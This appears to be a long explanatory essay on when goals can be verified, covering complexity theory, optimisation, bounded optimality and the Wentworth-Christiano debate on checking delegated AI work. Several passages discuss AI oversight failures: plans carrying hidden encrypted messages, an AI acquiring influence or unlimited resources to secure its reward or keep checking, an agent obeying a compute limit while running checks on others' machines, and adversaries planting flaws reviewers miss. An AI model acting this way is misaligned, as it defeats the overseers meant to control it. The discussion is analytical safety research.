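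Some objectives can be checked only long after the work is done. In a discussion of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), an essay on whether people can check work they delegate, one commenter lists technologies that looked good until people built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Some of the problems took decades to appear. An objective like "invent a product that does more good than harm" might be checkable only after it is too late to prevent most of the harm.

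### What a faster computer would not settle

A computer with unlimited speed could determine whether a chess move is a minimax move, but not whether a coin will land heads, which refrigerator is best for someone who cannot say what they want, or whether a joke is funny. People often call all of these hard to verify, but they need different remedies.

In one of Wentworth's examples, the obstacle is missing information about the world. A hundred workers each make one part of a product, which works only if every part is right. The product fails, and a worker wants to know whether their part was good. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the product fails about 63% of the time. Learning that it failed raises the probability that the worker made a mistake from 1% to only about 1.6%. More computing power would not improve this estimate, but taking the product apart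 might.

Another of his examples is a research paper which claims that a protein affects inflammation during a type of surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or badly faked data, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether the result is correct. Repeating the experiment could provide some of the missing information. Similarly, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* notes that checking the answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as answering it, and connects this with an earlier finding by Song and colleagues that language models could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall. Working for longer may help a model with a Sudoku grid, but it will not supply a date that the model never learned.

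Wentworth argues that most real-world problems are outside NP, and his best-known example is choosing a refrigerator. He says that he could not write a program to check whether a particular refrigerator is the best one for him by his long-term values. Even a perfect simulation of himself would not help, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is identical to those values. He also could not verify a supposed proof that one refrigerator is best, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

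A commenter replied that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. Counting the settings that make a formula true is a problem in the sense of complexity theory. Researchers generally believe that answers to it are hard to verify, but trying every setting would eventually find the right one. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the best refrigerator. If the buyer could write a quickly computable function to score each refrigerator, the problem would be in P, because a program could score them all and pick the highest.

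The reply is right about the refrigerator, because complexity classes describe relations that someone has already defined, and the buyer has not defined G. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues identify the same difficulty in training AI systems, where users often have only an implicit understanding of the objective. They propose learning a reward function from interaction with the user. A buyer who cannot state a rule may still be able to look at a refrigerator and say yes or no. This checks whether the buyer approves of the refrigerator, but they may approve of one that serves their long-term values badly.

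People may also have clear goals that conflict. Two players can each know exactly whether a change made a game more fun for them and still give opposite answers, so "make this game more fun" has no single G until someone decides whose opinion counts. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, gives this goal as an example of a task to reject because its grading is subjective. A developer could settle the disagreement with a voting rule, replacing the goal with "at least 60 of these 100 players prefer the new version", which is checkable after the players have tried it.

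Some goals, such as writing code without security holes, combine several of these difficulties. Someone first has to decide what counts as a hole, and Wentworth points out that writing an exact specification can take as much work as writing the code. Even with one, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it meets the specification. A programmer may still be able to write a formal proof that a particular program does, and a proof checker can then confirm the proof. The proof covers only the specification and its assumptions, so an attack that exploits something outside them may still work.

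Verifying that a plan contains no hidden message is difficult. If the first letters of its sentences spell out an instruction, a checker who knows to look there will find it at once. A checker who does not know the code would have to try many, and with enough codes almost any text appears to contain some message. The objective therefore has to specify whose messages count, and the checker may not know which code the writer and reader agreed on. If they used good encryption, finding the message without the key may also be computationally infeasible.

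Machine-learning researchers usually use "verifiable" more loosely. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) counts mathematics and software engineering as verifiable domains because their tasks have standard answer forms, reference solutions or tests that a program can run, unlike open-ended tasks in areas such as healthcare. This usage describes what is convenient for training, but it groups tasks by subject. A program can pass every available test and still have a security hole, and a chess position has an exact answer though nobody has the reference solution.

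### A taxonomy based on missing context

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the input determines the correct output. He uses X for the input, Y for the target output, and C for any relevant context that the input lacks. Entropy, written H(Y), measures in bits how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the input. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. He calls the fraction

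R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

the reliability ceiling of the task, and proves that no model can exceed it, if reliability means the fraction of the uncertainty about Y that the model's output removes.

Suppose users ask for a greeting in French or German, either formal or informal, with all four combinations equally likely. The target then has 2 bits of uncertainty. A request that specifies the language but not the formality removes 1 bit, so the ceiling is 1/2. Majumdar splits the remaining gap into a part that more context could close, δᵣ, and a part that depends on subjective judgements with no fixed value, δᵤ. If the user's profile records a preference for formal greetings, the gap of 1/2 is entirely δᵣ.

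This gives three kinds of task:

| Majumdar's category | Condition | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | δᵣ = 0 and δᵤ = 0 | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | δᵣ > 0 and δᵤ = 0 | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, code with an ambiguous specification |
| Unverifiable | δᵤ > 0 | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Majumdar also proves that if δᵤ is above zero, no deterministic check that sees only the input and output can be perfectly accurate. This is because two evaluators accept different outputs for the same input, so a fixed check must give the wrong result for at least one of them. A check can still accept many different outputs, such as thousands of programs that do the same job, provided the input determines which ones are acceptable.

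The boundary between the two gaps depends partly on the goal's wording. Majumdar treats a user's style preferences as context that a model could receive, but aesthetic judgement in general as unresolvable. So "write a poem that this reader will like" may be ideally verifiable even though "write a good poem" is not.

As evidence, he compares the best scores on published benchmarks. On benchmarks where the five leading models score about the same, the best score is close to perfect in mathematics but usually well below the maximum in writing. A permanent ceiling would produce this pattern, but so could a strict grading scale or a weakness common to current models.

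In an appendix, Majumdar relates fully verifiable tasks to P, ideally verifiable tasks to NP, with the missing context as the certificate, and unverifiable tasks to problems without efficient checks. He warns that this is "not a formal equivalence", because the input to a fully verifiable task can determine an output that nobody can feasibly compute. In chess with a tie-breaking rule, for example, the position determines the minimax move, so the task of finding it is fully verifiable in his sense, but no known method can check the move with a realistic amount of computation.

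The comparison with NP has another weakness. In NP, no certificate can make the verifier accept a false claim, so a checker can safely use one from an untrusted source. A checker who relies on outside sources for missing context has no such protection. If a database gives the wrong capital for a country, for example, the checker will accept the wrong answer. Majumdar's taxonomy helps identify missing information and disagreement, but it does not provide a budget for computation.

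### Ten goals compared

| Goal | When a check is possible | Who or what can check | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve this equation | Before | Anyone who can substitute the answer into the equation | Finding the solution, since checking is easy |
| Play the minimax move in Nim | Before | The player or an observer, with binary arithmetic | Almost none |
| Win this game of chess | After | A program that applies the rules | The opponent's replies are unknown in advance |
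| Play the minimax move in a chess middlegame | Never, with known methods, in most positions | Nobody, although tables cover some endings | Computation |
| Write code without security holes | Before, if someone can supply a proof; otherwise an attack may reveal a hole later | A proof checker, for an exact specification; testers can find holes but not rule them out | Computation, and vagueness about what counts as a hole |
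| Propose a plan with no hidden message | Often never, although a message may come to light later | Someone who knows the possible codes | Missing information about the code, and computation if the message is encrypted |
| Make one part correctly in a hundred-part product | Before, if someone can test the part alone; sometimes not even after a failure | An inspector with access to the part | Missing information |
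| Report a true result in biology | After further experiments | Other laboratories, with some risk of error | Missing information |
| Choose the best refrigerator for me | Partly, after years of use | The buyer, who never tries most of the alternatives | Vagueness, and missing information |
| Make this game more fun | After people play it | A chosen group of players, under an agreed voting rule | Disagreement |

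## Optimising with a check and without one

You can use the total distance of a round trip to check that the trip is short enough, but not that it is the shortest. The same holds for any score U that is quick to compute. One evaluation of U is enough to check whether a solution meets the objective "find an x with U(x) at least c", but not "find the x with the highest U".

### Good enough and best

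In the knapsack problem, a traveller has to choose what to carry. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are four items.

| Weight (kg) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The items weighing 4 and 6 kilograms fill the bag and are worth 13. Anyone can check that this selection fits and is worth at least 13 by adding up two weights and two values. To check that it is the best selection, the traveller could go through all 16 combinations, but with 100 items there would be about 10³⁰.

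A shorter argument shows that 13 is the best possible value. If the traveller could cut items into pieces, they would pack the 5-kilogram item first, because it has the highest value per kilogram, and fill the other 5 kilograms from the items weighing 3 and 6, which are both worth 4/3 per kilogram. This load is worth 7 + 5 × 4/3, or about 13.67. Cutting only adds options, so no bag of whole items can be worth more than this, and because the values are whole numbers, none can be worth more than 13.

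The bound of 13.67 is a certificate, and a checker can confirm it without repeating the packing. At a rate of 4/3 per kilogram, only the 5-kilogram item is worth more than its weight implies, and the excess is 1/3 in total. No bag within the 10-kilogram limit can therefore be worth more than 10 × 4/3 + 1/3, or about 13.67.

With a limit of 17 kilograms, the same method gives a bound of 22.75, but the best bag is worth only 20. The bound doesn't rule out a bag worth 21 or 22, but a different argument does. The four items together weigh 18 kilograms, so at least one must be left out. They are worth 24 in total and the least valuable is worth 4, so no bag can be worth more than 20.

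When a bound leaves a gap like this, programs usually split the problem into bags that contain a certain item and bags that do not, then compute a bound for each case. The finished list of cases is also a certificate, but it can be enormous. Suppose there are 101 items, each with weight 2 and value 2, and the weight limit is 101. Fifty items fit, for a value of 100. The bound is 101, and it stays at 101 in every case where the program has decided whether to include 50 items or fewer, so the program needs at least 2⁵¹ cases, more than two quadrillion. A much shorter proof is that every bag has an even value, so none is worth 101. As in Nim, someone has to notice a pattern to find the short proof.

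For some problems, a matching bound always exists. If the traveller can cut the items, the bound from charging by the kilogram equals the value of the best load. The largest flow of water through a network of pipes always equals the smallest total capacity of a set of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the destination. An engineer can therefore prove that a flow is the largest possible by identifying such a set whose total capacity equals the flow.

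Checking that x is the best candidate is, in general, coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Any question of the form "does some x score more than c?" can be turned into such a check by adding a candidate that scores exactly c. The added candidate is the best exactly when the answer is no, so a fast check for "best" could be used to confirm every no answer. If the best x always had a short certificate showing that it is best, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

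### Satisficing

In papers from 1955 and 1956, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and animals usually look for something good enough, because they lack the time and knowledge to find the best. He called this satisficing. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian describe a satisficing system as one that deliberates until it reaches a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level".

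Someone selling a house can work this way. Suppose one offer arrives each week, every price between £200,000 and £300,000 is equally likely, and each week of waiting costs £2,000. The seller does best by accepting the first offer of at least £280,000. At that level, waiting for one more offer would improve the price by £2,000 on average, which is what the extra week costs. The seller never has to find out whether a better buyer would have come later.

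This calculation requires the seller to know how offers are distributed. If the aspiration level is too high, the search may never end. A traveller with a 17-kilogram limit who insists on a bag worth 21 will not find one. To know that no such bag exists, they need the kind of proof that satisficing was supposed to make unnecessary. Simon's answer was that the level falls when the search goes badly and rises when it goes well. Russell and Subramanian object that his work described how such systems behave without giving a general method for designing good ones.

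### Optimisation at almost no cost

Even a very powerful optimiser needs a way to score candidates. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (Christiano, 2019) describes a hypothetical box called Opt. Given a program U that assigns a number to every string of n bits, Opt returns the string with the highest number, using only as much computation as n evaluations of U. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ evaluations, which for n = 100 is about 10³⁰ instead of 100.

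With Opt, "best" would be nearly as easy to check as "good enough". The traveller could run Opt on the value of the bag and compare the result with their own choice. Opt could also be used to answer any question in NP if U gave 1 to a valid certificate and 0 to everything else. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, objected that the worst case must really take 2ⁿ evaluations. This is provable for any method that can run U but cannot read its code. Christiano does not claim that anyone could build Opt. He finds it vaguely similar to modern machine learning and easier to analyse.

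Opt would not help a chess player much. Specifying one of 32 legal moves takes 5 bits, so Opt would reduce 32 evaluations to 5. But if U is the minimax value of the move, each evaluation still requires a search of the game tree.

Searching over whole strategies runs into another limit. A strategy's guaranteed result is its result against the worst replies, so U would have to find those replies. Opt could find them, but U has to be an ordinary program, which cannot call Opt. A commenter called Buck made the general point that Opt has the power of NP but not of Σ₂P. It could find an input on which a given policy behaves badly, but not a policy that behaves well in the worst case.

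Christiano uses Opt to sketch a simple AI system with no safety measures. The system records data from its sensors, including a reward channel. Opt finds a program M that predicts the data well, and then a policy that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. Scoring candidates in both searches takes little compute, since a computer can compare predictions with the records and add up the simulated reward. Christiano warns that such a system may acquire influence to secure its reward.

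He would prefer an AI that is just as good at acquiring influence but uses it to give people the security and resources to reflect, and that continues to respond to their instructions. Nobody has a program U that scores policies on this. He hopes to train a second policy to answer questions using everything the first policy knows, but this also needs an objective that rewards good answers. He leaves open whether such an objective exists, and says a clear argument that it is impossible would also be valuable.

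### Universal search

Leonid Levin's universal search is a real algorithm, which Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, dates to 1973. It applies to inversion problems, in which g is a function that is quick to compute and the task is to find a y with g(y) = x. To factor 8,051, for example, g multiplies two numbers and x is 8,051. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple version by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, which works as follows:

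1. List all possible programs in a fixed order.
2. Run the first program on every second step, the second program on every second step that remains, and so on, which gives the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.
3. Whenever a program stops and prints some y, compute g(y) and compare it with x.
4. If they match, print y and stop. If not, continue with the other programs.

If program number k finds the answer in t steps, including the check, the whole search takes at most about 2ᵏ × t steps. In Levin's own version, a program l bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, and the search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps.

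The factor 2ˡ does not depend on x, so however large the problem gets, the search is slower than the fastest program by at most a constant factor, even though nobody knows which program that is. If P equals NP, universal search already finds solutions to satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. The guarantee has little practical value, however, because for a 100-bit program that takes one second, the upper limit on the search time is about 4 × 10²² years.

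Universal search depends on the comparison in step 3. Hutter explains that the search has to verify results because a program's output "can be anything", and many short programs simply print a number and stop. When the task is factoring, the search discards their output at once. When the task is to name the minimax move in a chess middlegame, one of these programs will soon name a legal move, and the search cannot check whether it is the right one. If a formula is unsatisfiable, universal search runs forever, because no number of failed candidates proves that no solution exists.

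Hutter's algorithm replaces the check on each output with a proof about the program. It starts from a formal specification of the function, such as a slow program that is known to be correct. Three processes then run side by side:

- With 10% of the time, one process goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. When a proof shows that some program p always gives the same output as the specification and never takes longer than a bound t, the process adds p and t to a list.
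- With another 10%, a process computes the time bounds on the list for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
- With the remaining 80%, a process runs that program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time with whichever program is then the fastest, until one finishes.

The algorithm prints this output without checking it, because the proof covers every input. For Nim, the specification could be backward induction. The algorithm would eventually find a proof that binary addition without carrying gives the same moves, and it would use the addition from then on.

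The running time is at most 5 times the proven bound of the best program, plus one term for finding the proof and another for computing the bound. Hutter calls the constants in these terms tremendous. The term for finding the proof contains the factor 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹, where l is now the length of the proof in bits, so a proof of only 1,000 bits gives more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. His theorem also cannot make a hard problem easy. For example, no polynomial-time program plays unbounded chess perfectly on an n by n board, so his algorithm does not either.

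Hutter gives matrix multiplication as an example of a problem that suits his method but not Levin's, because checking a product takes as long as computing it by the methods he considers. Freivalds's randomised check is faster but can err, so the contrast holds only for checks that never do. Hutter's method also needs the problem to be well specified, which is a more serious restriction. He says that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems, such as choosing the best refrigerator.

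### Checking unfinished answers

Checking only finished answers can give a search too little guidance. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for language models, which write one token at a time. The task is to produce a string that satisfies a constraint and that the model has some chance of writing.

Finding a string that meets a constraint can be NP-hard even when a finished string is easy to check. For example, a string of zeros and ones can represent a choice of items, with a 1 for each item taken, and the constraint can be that their weights add up to an exact target. For the weights 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a target of 10, the string 0101 works because it selects 4 and 6. Any string can be checked by adding the chosen weights, but finding a valid one is, in general, an NP-hard version of the knapsack problem.

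Botta and colleagues then add a process verifier, a program that takes the beginning of a string and determines whether any continuation would satisfy the constraint. In their simplest example, the only acceptable string is D zeros, and the model writes zeros and ones with equal probability. Without a process verifier, the model writes whole strings until one passes, which takes an average of D × 2ᴰ calls to the model. Redrawing each digit until the process verifier accepts it reduces the average to 2D calls. For a string of 20 digits, the average falls from about 21 million calls to 40.

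A process verifier does much more than check a finished answer. After the digits 01, it has to determine whether some of the items weighing 5 and 6 add up to the remaining 6. With many items, this is the knapsack problem. A perfect process verifier for an NP-hard task must itself solve an NP-hard problem, so the theorem's saving comes from moving the difficulty into the verifier.

In practice, developers train an approximate verifier. Botta and colleagues trained one to help the code model CodeLlama write test cases for Python functions, and let the model erase its last few tokens when the verifier gave a bad score. This method was more accurate than the usual ones, produced more varied output and took less computation. Their theorems assume a perfect verifier, though, and they note that a trained one probably becomes less accurate on text unlike its training data.

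### Acting on an estimate

A chess program that searches a few turns ahead and estimates the rest is much like a language model with a trained verifier. In Demski's terms, it is a control process because it cannot take back a move in a real game, but it contains a selection process because it can try out and discard millions of sequences of moves before choosing a move.

Nothing is hidden in chess, so a player is uncertain about such an estimate only because they have not done the calculation. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an imaginary player, Alexei, who has no logical uncertainty because he can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but for each possible game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do.

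Standard probability theory fits Alexei better than it fits a chess player. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows from the rules, so the probability that a certain move wins must be 0 or 1, and an estimate of 70% is strictly a mistake. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard. They treat probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements and require that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market kept charging 30 pence for bets that pay £1 if a certain digit of π is a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, as appears true, a trader could profit for ever by selling such bets. The prices must therefore approach 10 pence, unless some quick method predicts the digits.

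Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run, not the accuracy of any one estimate. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty as an open problem.

Researchers can check a game-playing program's estimates as a group even when they cannot check most of them individually. They could take endgame positions that the program rates as 70% likely to be won and look them up in a table. If about 70% are won, the estimates are reliable for that kind of position. They may be less reliable for middlegames, where no table exists.

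### A utility function nobody can compute

Some researchers have considered giving an AI a goal that is exactly defined but impossible to compute. Christiano (2012) outlines one in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying what an AI should value by describing a process that would work it out, instead of listing the values. In Christiano's proposal, as summarised in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a mathematical model of one human brain spends centuries in a simulated environment reflecting on what is good, and the AI's utility function U is whatever function the brain settles on.

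The essay compares this with the definition "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". No computer could count these primes, but their number is exactly defined and easy to estimate. By the prime number theorem, dividing a large number N by its natural logarithm gives roughly the number of primes below N, and for an N of this size the result is off by about one part in 10³⁰. So an agent can act sensibly on a quantity it will never compute exactly.

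No theorem estimates the result of centuries of human reflection the way the prime number theorem estimates how many primes lie below a given number. An AI would have to estimate U from what it knows about people, and nobody could compare the estimate with the true value. An AI might not even be able to reason usefully about such an abstract definition. Christiano does not consider the proposal an adequate solution. He claims only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

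### The best program for the machine

An agent that cannot compute the best action can still have a good way of choosing actions, which is how Russell and Subramanian define success. In their chess example, a program on an ordinary computer searches every game to the end and returns the minimax move. It would eventually find the right move if nothing interrupted it, but under tournament rules it loses on time. They estimate that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

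They therefore define optimality for programs instead of actions. Let V(l, M, E) be the average result of program l when it runs on machine M in environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest V among those M can run. At least one such program exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many different programs.

Their simplest results concern an agent with several decision procedures, each with a known running time t and a known average quality q. With a fixed deadline, the agent should choose the procedure with the highest q among those that finish in time. If instead each second reduces the decision's value by c, it should choose the procedure with the highest q − ct. Suppose a chess program can choose a move of quality 0.5 in 1 second, 0.7 in 10 seconds or 0.75 in 60 seconds. With a deadline of 30 seconds, it should take 10 seconds. It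 should also take 10 seconds if each second reduces the move's value by 0.01, but only 1 second if the reduction is 0.03.

Bounded optimality is a feasible goal by definition, but not necessarily an easy one to check. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which has about 67 million bits and so 2 to the power 67 million possible programs. Confirming that one of them is the best would require ruling out the rest. Das, a computer scientist who supports bounded optimality as a goal, concedes that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent is typically intractable, and that it is not obvious which set of problems the designer should expect the agent to face. Designers can compare the results of the programs they have and keep the best one, but they won't know how far it is from the optimum.

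### The agent that never stops checking

An agent may also spend too much effort on a check that is easy. Bostrom describes such a case in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips, which seems modest, since a cheap count would show when to stop. The argument that it would not stop has five premises:

1. The agent cares only about whether there are one million paperclips, so it values a plan by the probability that this goal is met.
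2. The agent can never be completely certain, because its sensors or its memory could be wrong.
3. Some further action, such as another count with better instruments, would always raise the probability of success a little.
4. Nothing that this action uses up matters to the agent.
5. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected value.

The agent therefore goes on checking for ever. If more computers and better sensors make the checks more reliable, it also has a reason to acquire them without limit. Some writers call this the over-verification problem.

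The argument assumes that further checking always helps, which is true only while the agent can still correct a failure. A check does not by itself raise the probability of success. If the agent is 99% sure it has made enough paperclips and counts them again, the count will probably make it surer but may reveal a shortfall, and its confidence after the count will average 99%. Counting helps only because the agent can then make any missing paperclips.

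The argument also assumes an idealised agent with a single goal, and a trained system may not maximise anything so consistently. For an agent that did, an objective that is hard to check would give a stronger incentive to keep checking than making paperclips would. After counting the paperclips two or three times, the agent would have almost no doubt left to remove. An agent with no time limit that wanted to be as sure as possible of the minimax move in a chess position could keep making real progress until it had examined something like 10⁶⁰ final positions.

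One reply is to penalise the agent for the time it takes. Suppose there is a 1% risk of a shortfall, and each hour of counting and repair removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The first hour adds 0.9 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If the penalty for each hour is equivalent to losing 0.1 percentage points of that probability, the agent stops after one hour. Even if the penalty is equivalent to losing only one in a billion, it stops after seven.

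The penalty for delay has to apply for as long as the agent can act. Russell and Subramanian point out that a fixed penalty per unit of time is only an approximation, because utility has a finite range and the losses cannot add up forever. Once further delay no longer lowers its utility, the agent has no more reason to stop. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and argues that it would not acquire resources first because that would delay the milk. This seems right until the delivery. Afterwards the agent might still doubt that it had delivered the milk, and since late milk is better than none, it would have a reason to keep checking.

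Another reply is to use a threshold, as in satisficing. The threshold has to apply to the probability of success, so that the agent accepts any plan with, say, a 99.9% chance of meeting its goal. If the threshold applied only to the number of paperclips, the agent would still maximise the probability of reaching it. An agent that accepts 99.9% has no need to check for ever, but it could still choose a plan that does, because that plan also passes the threshold. Which plan it chooses depends on the order in which it considers them. And if the objective is to play the minimax move in a difficult position, there may be no plan that reaches 99.9% with the computation available, in which case an agent that requires this level will keep searching.

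A designer could instead give the agent a fixed budget of computation and use its best answer when the budget runs out. This works if the machine or an operator enforces the limit, for example by switching off a chess program after ten seconds. If the limit is only a rule that the agent follows, its wording matters. An agent told to use no more than a billion steps on its own computer could obey the rule and still run further checks on someone else's.

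Deadlines remove the incentive more directly. If the goal is to have one million paperclips at midnight tonight, checking after midnight gains the agent nothing, because no discovery can change whether it succeeded. Before midnight the incentive remains, but the agent can use only the resources it can acquire in time.

Competing aims can also give an agent a reason to stop checking. People seldom count the same thing thousands of times, partly because they have other uses for their time. An AI that had to make ten million paperclips every year would have a similar reason to stop counting. If it took over the world's resources to recount this year's paperclips, people might resist and disrupt next year's production, and that risk is probably larger than the chance that the total is still wrong after thousands of counts. But this argument depends on people being able to resist, and an agent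 with a target for every future year also has a reason to secure resources early.

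## Whether checking is easier than producing

People who supervise AI systems often hope to check work that they could not have done themselves, and for some tasks they clearly can. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm the right answer in a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but seeing whether the site works takes very little time.

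In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it. He concedes that people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model, because they are not good at finding subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real takes much less effort than finding it.

Some researchers want to apply this principle to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that building very powerful AI safely may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If people can recognise good alignment research, they could delegate much of the work to AI systems that do it better than they can.

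### Programs that halt and products of two primes

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth objects to the principle that checking is easier than producing. He thinks people get the intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. He writes that they can conclude only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Even this is true only of some NP problems, and only if P differs from NP.

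His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, that is, eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's text, loops forever if H answers "halts", and stops if H answers "does not halt". H's answer about D would be wrong in either case.

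It can be hard to tell whether even a single program halts. A short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it halts, because since 1742 mathematicians have neither found such a number nor proved that none exists.

Several commenters replied that Wentworth was comparing two different tasks. The producer in his example can choose any program, while the checker must check whatever program it is given. If the producer also had to prove that a given program halts, producing would be the harder task. One commenter added that P and NP classify problems, not particular kinds of proof. If the two sides may agree on any valid kind of proof, checking is never harder than producing, because the checker can ignore the submitted proof and repeat the producer's work. This argument is correct in theory, but it does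 not help a supervisor with less computing power than the system they supervise.

Another commenter offered what they considered a better example, the semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes. A computer can easily make one by finding two 1,000-digit primes and multiplying them, but nobody knows a fast way to check that a 2,000-digit number is a semiprime without factoring it. A dishonest supplier could deliver the product of three primes of about 667 digits each, and the buyer could not tell. The buyer also could not check by repeating the supplier's work, because the supplier chose the primes at random and the buyer would have to guess thousands of random bits.

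If the supplier hands over the factors along with the number, the buyer can check the number quickly by testing that each factor is prime and multiplying them together. The check is hard without the factors, so a supervisor should ask for the working as well as the result.

Supervisors can also restrict what the producer may submit. A commenter gives the example of websites that let strangers post text. Writing harmless HTML, the code behind web pages, is easy, but checking that someone else's HTML is harmless is hard. Most sites therefore accept only a simpler notation, such as Markdown, which makes harmful code much easier to exclude.

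### Flaws that someone points out

In a comment replying to Wentworth, Paul Christiano says he thinks most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience, not from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and users can tell that software is useful without being able to write it.

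He also argued that hard cases matter little if the checker can refuse them. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches. Checking it would take a very precise instrument and an exact definition of "tall", but the customer can simply ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can tell the programmer to try again.

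Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary. A producer who wants bad work to pass will look for work that seems clear to the checker but is wrong, so the checker will not think to send it back. He also thinks the everyday examples depend on tolerance for mistakes. He says almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence.

Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. For fraud, he thinks a meaningful chance of detection is enough to make delegation work. If an overseer has a 20% chance of catching each fraud, a worker who commits 20 frauds will escape detection only about 1% of the time. That is a strong deterrent when each fraud does limited damage. But the worker has an 80% chance of getting away with the first fraud, so the deterrent is much less adequate if a single fraud could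 be catastrophic.

Security is a difficult case for Christiano because he accepts that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. A defender has to examine everything to find a single flaw that an attacker has hidden. But he thinks delegation depends more on whether people can recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out, because AI systems will help look for flaws. In software, people usually can. Even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind a claimed vulnerability, the person who found it can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack.

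As evidence, Christiano cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. He looked at some of the results and judged that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly when shown them. He said he had not seen an attack that took significant expertise or time to recognise as plausible. His impression is informal and based on code written by humans, so it provides little evidence about attacks that a more capable AI system might design.

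Wentworth made a more general objection to this kind of evidence. If there were flaws that people could not recognise even when shown them, people would mostly not know about them, so the absence of known examples proves little. For example, suppose there are 100 such flaws and each has a 1% chance of coming to light. The chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Finding no examples should therefore raise the odds that there are no such flaws, rather than 100, by a factor of only about 2.7.

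He suggested jury trials as indirect evidence. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which he took to mean that ordinary people sometimes cannot verify a problem in a lawyer's argument even when the other lawyer points it out. A commenter objected that jurors may also misunderstand the legal criteria or ignore them, so their unreliability does not show that they cannot follow the arguments.

Christiano replied that, instead of waiting for flaws to emerge, researchers can look for ones that take an hour to recognise, then ten, then a hundred, and see how quickly examples become rare. They can also ask people to create such flaws on purpose, in areas like software where a demonstration settles who is right. Planting flaws largely answers the objection about missing evidence, because the experimenters know how many there are. It leaves open whether an AI system could create worse flaws than the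 participants did.

Another commenter asked how recognising flaws would show that a system has none left. Fixing the problems an AI system points out is useful, but the user also has to know that it has pointed out all the important ones. By then Christiano had left the discussion without reaching agreement with Wentworth.

### How good a checker has to be

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in his 2024 essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess was that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy and that delegation therefore works. Wentworth believes the opposite, based partly on the objects in his house. He writes that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find faults he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed desk and screen can give him a sore neck hours later, and he may not know why. Manufacturers have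 little reason to fix faults that buyers do not notice, and he expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way.

Several commenters thought the essay misdescribed Christiano's view. One wrote that his claim is that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. On that view, hidden faults in a keyboard matter only if the buyer could make a better keyboard more easily than notice the faults. Another commenter said they could tell whether a bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one. Christiano did not reply to the essay.

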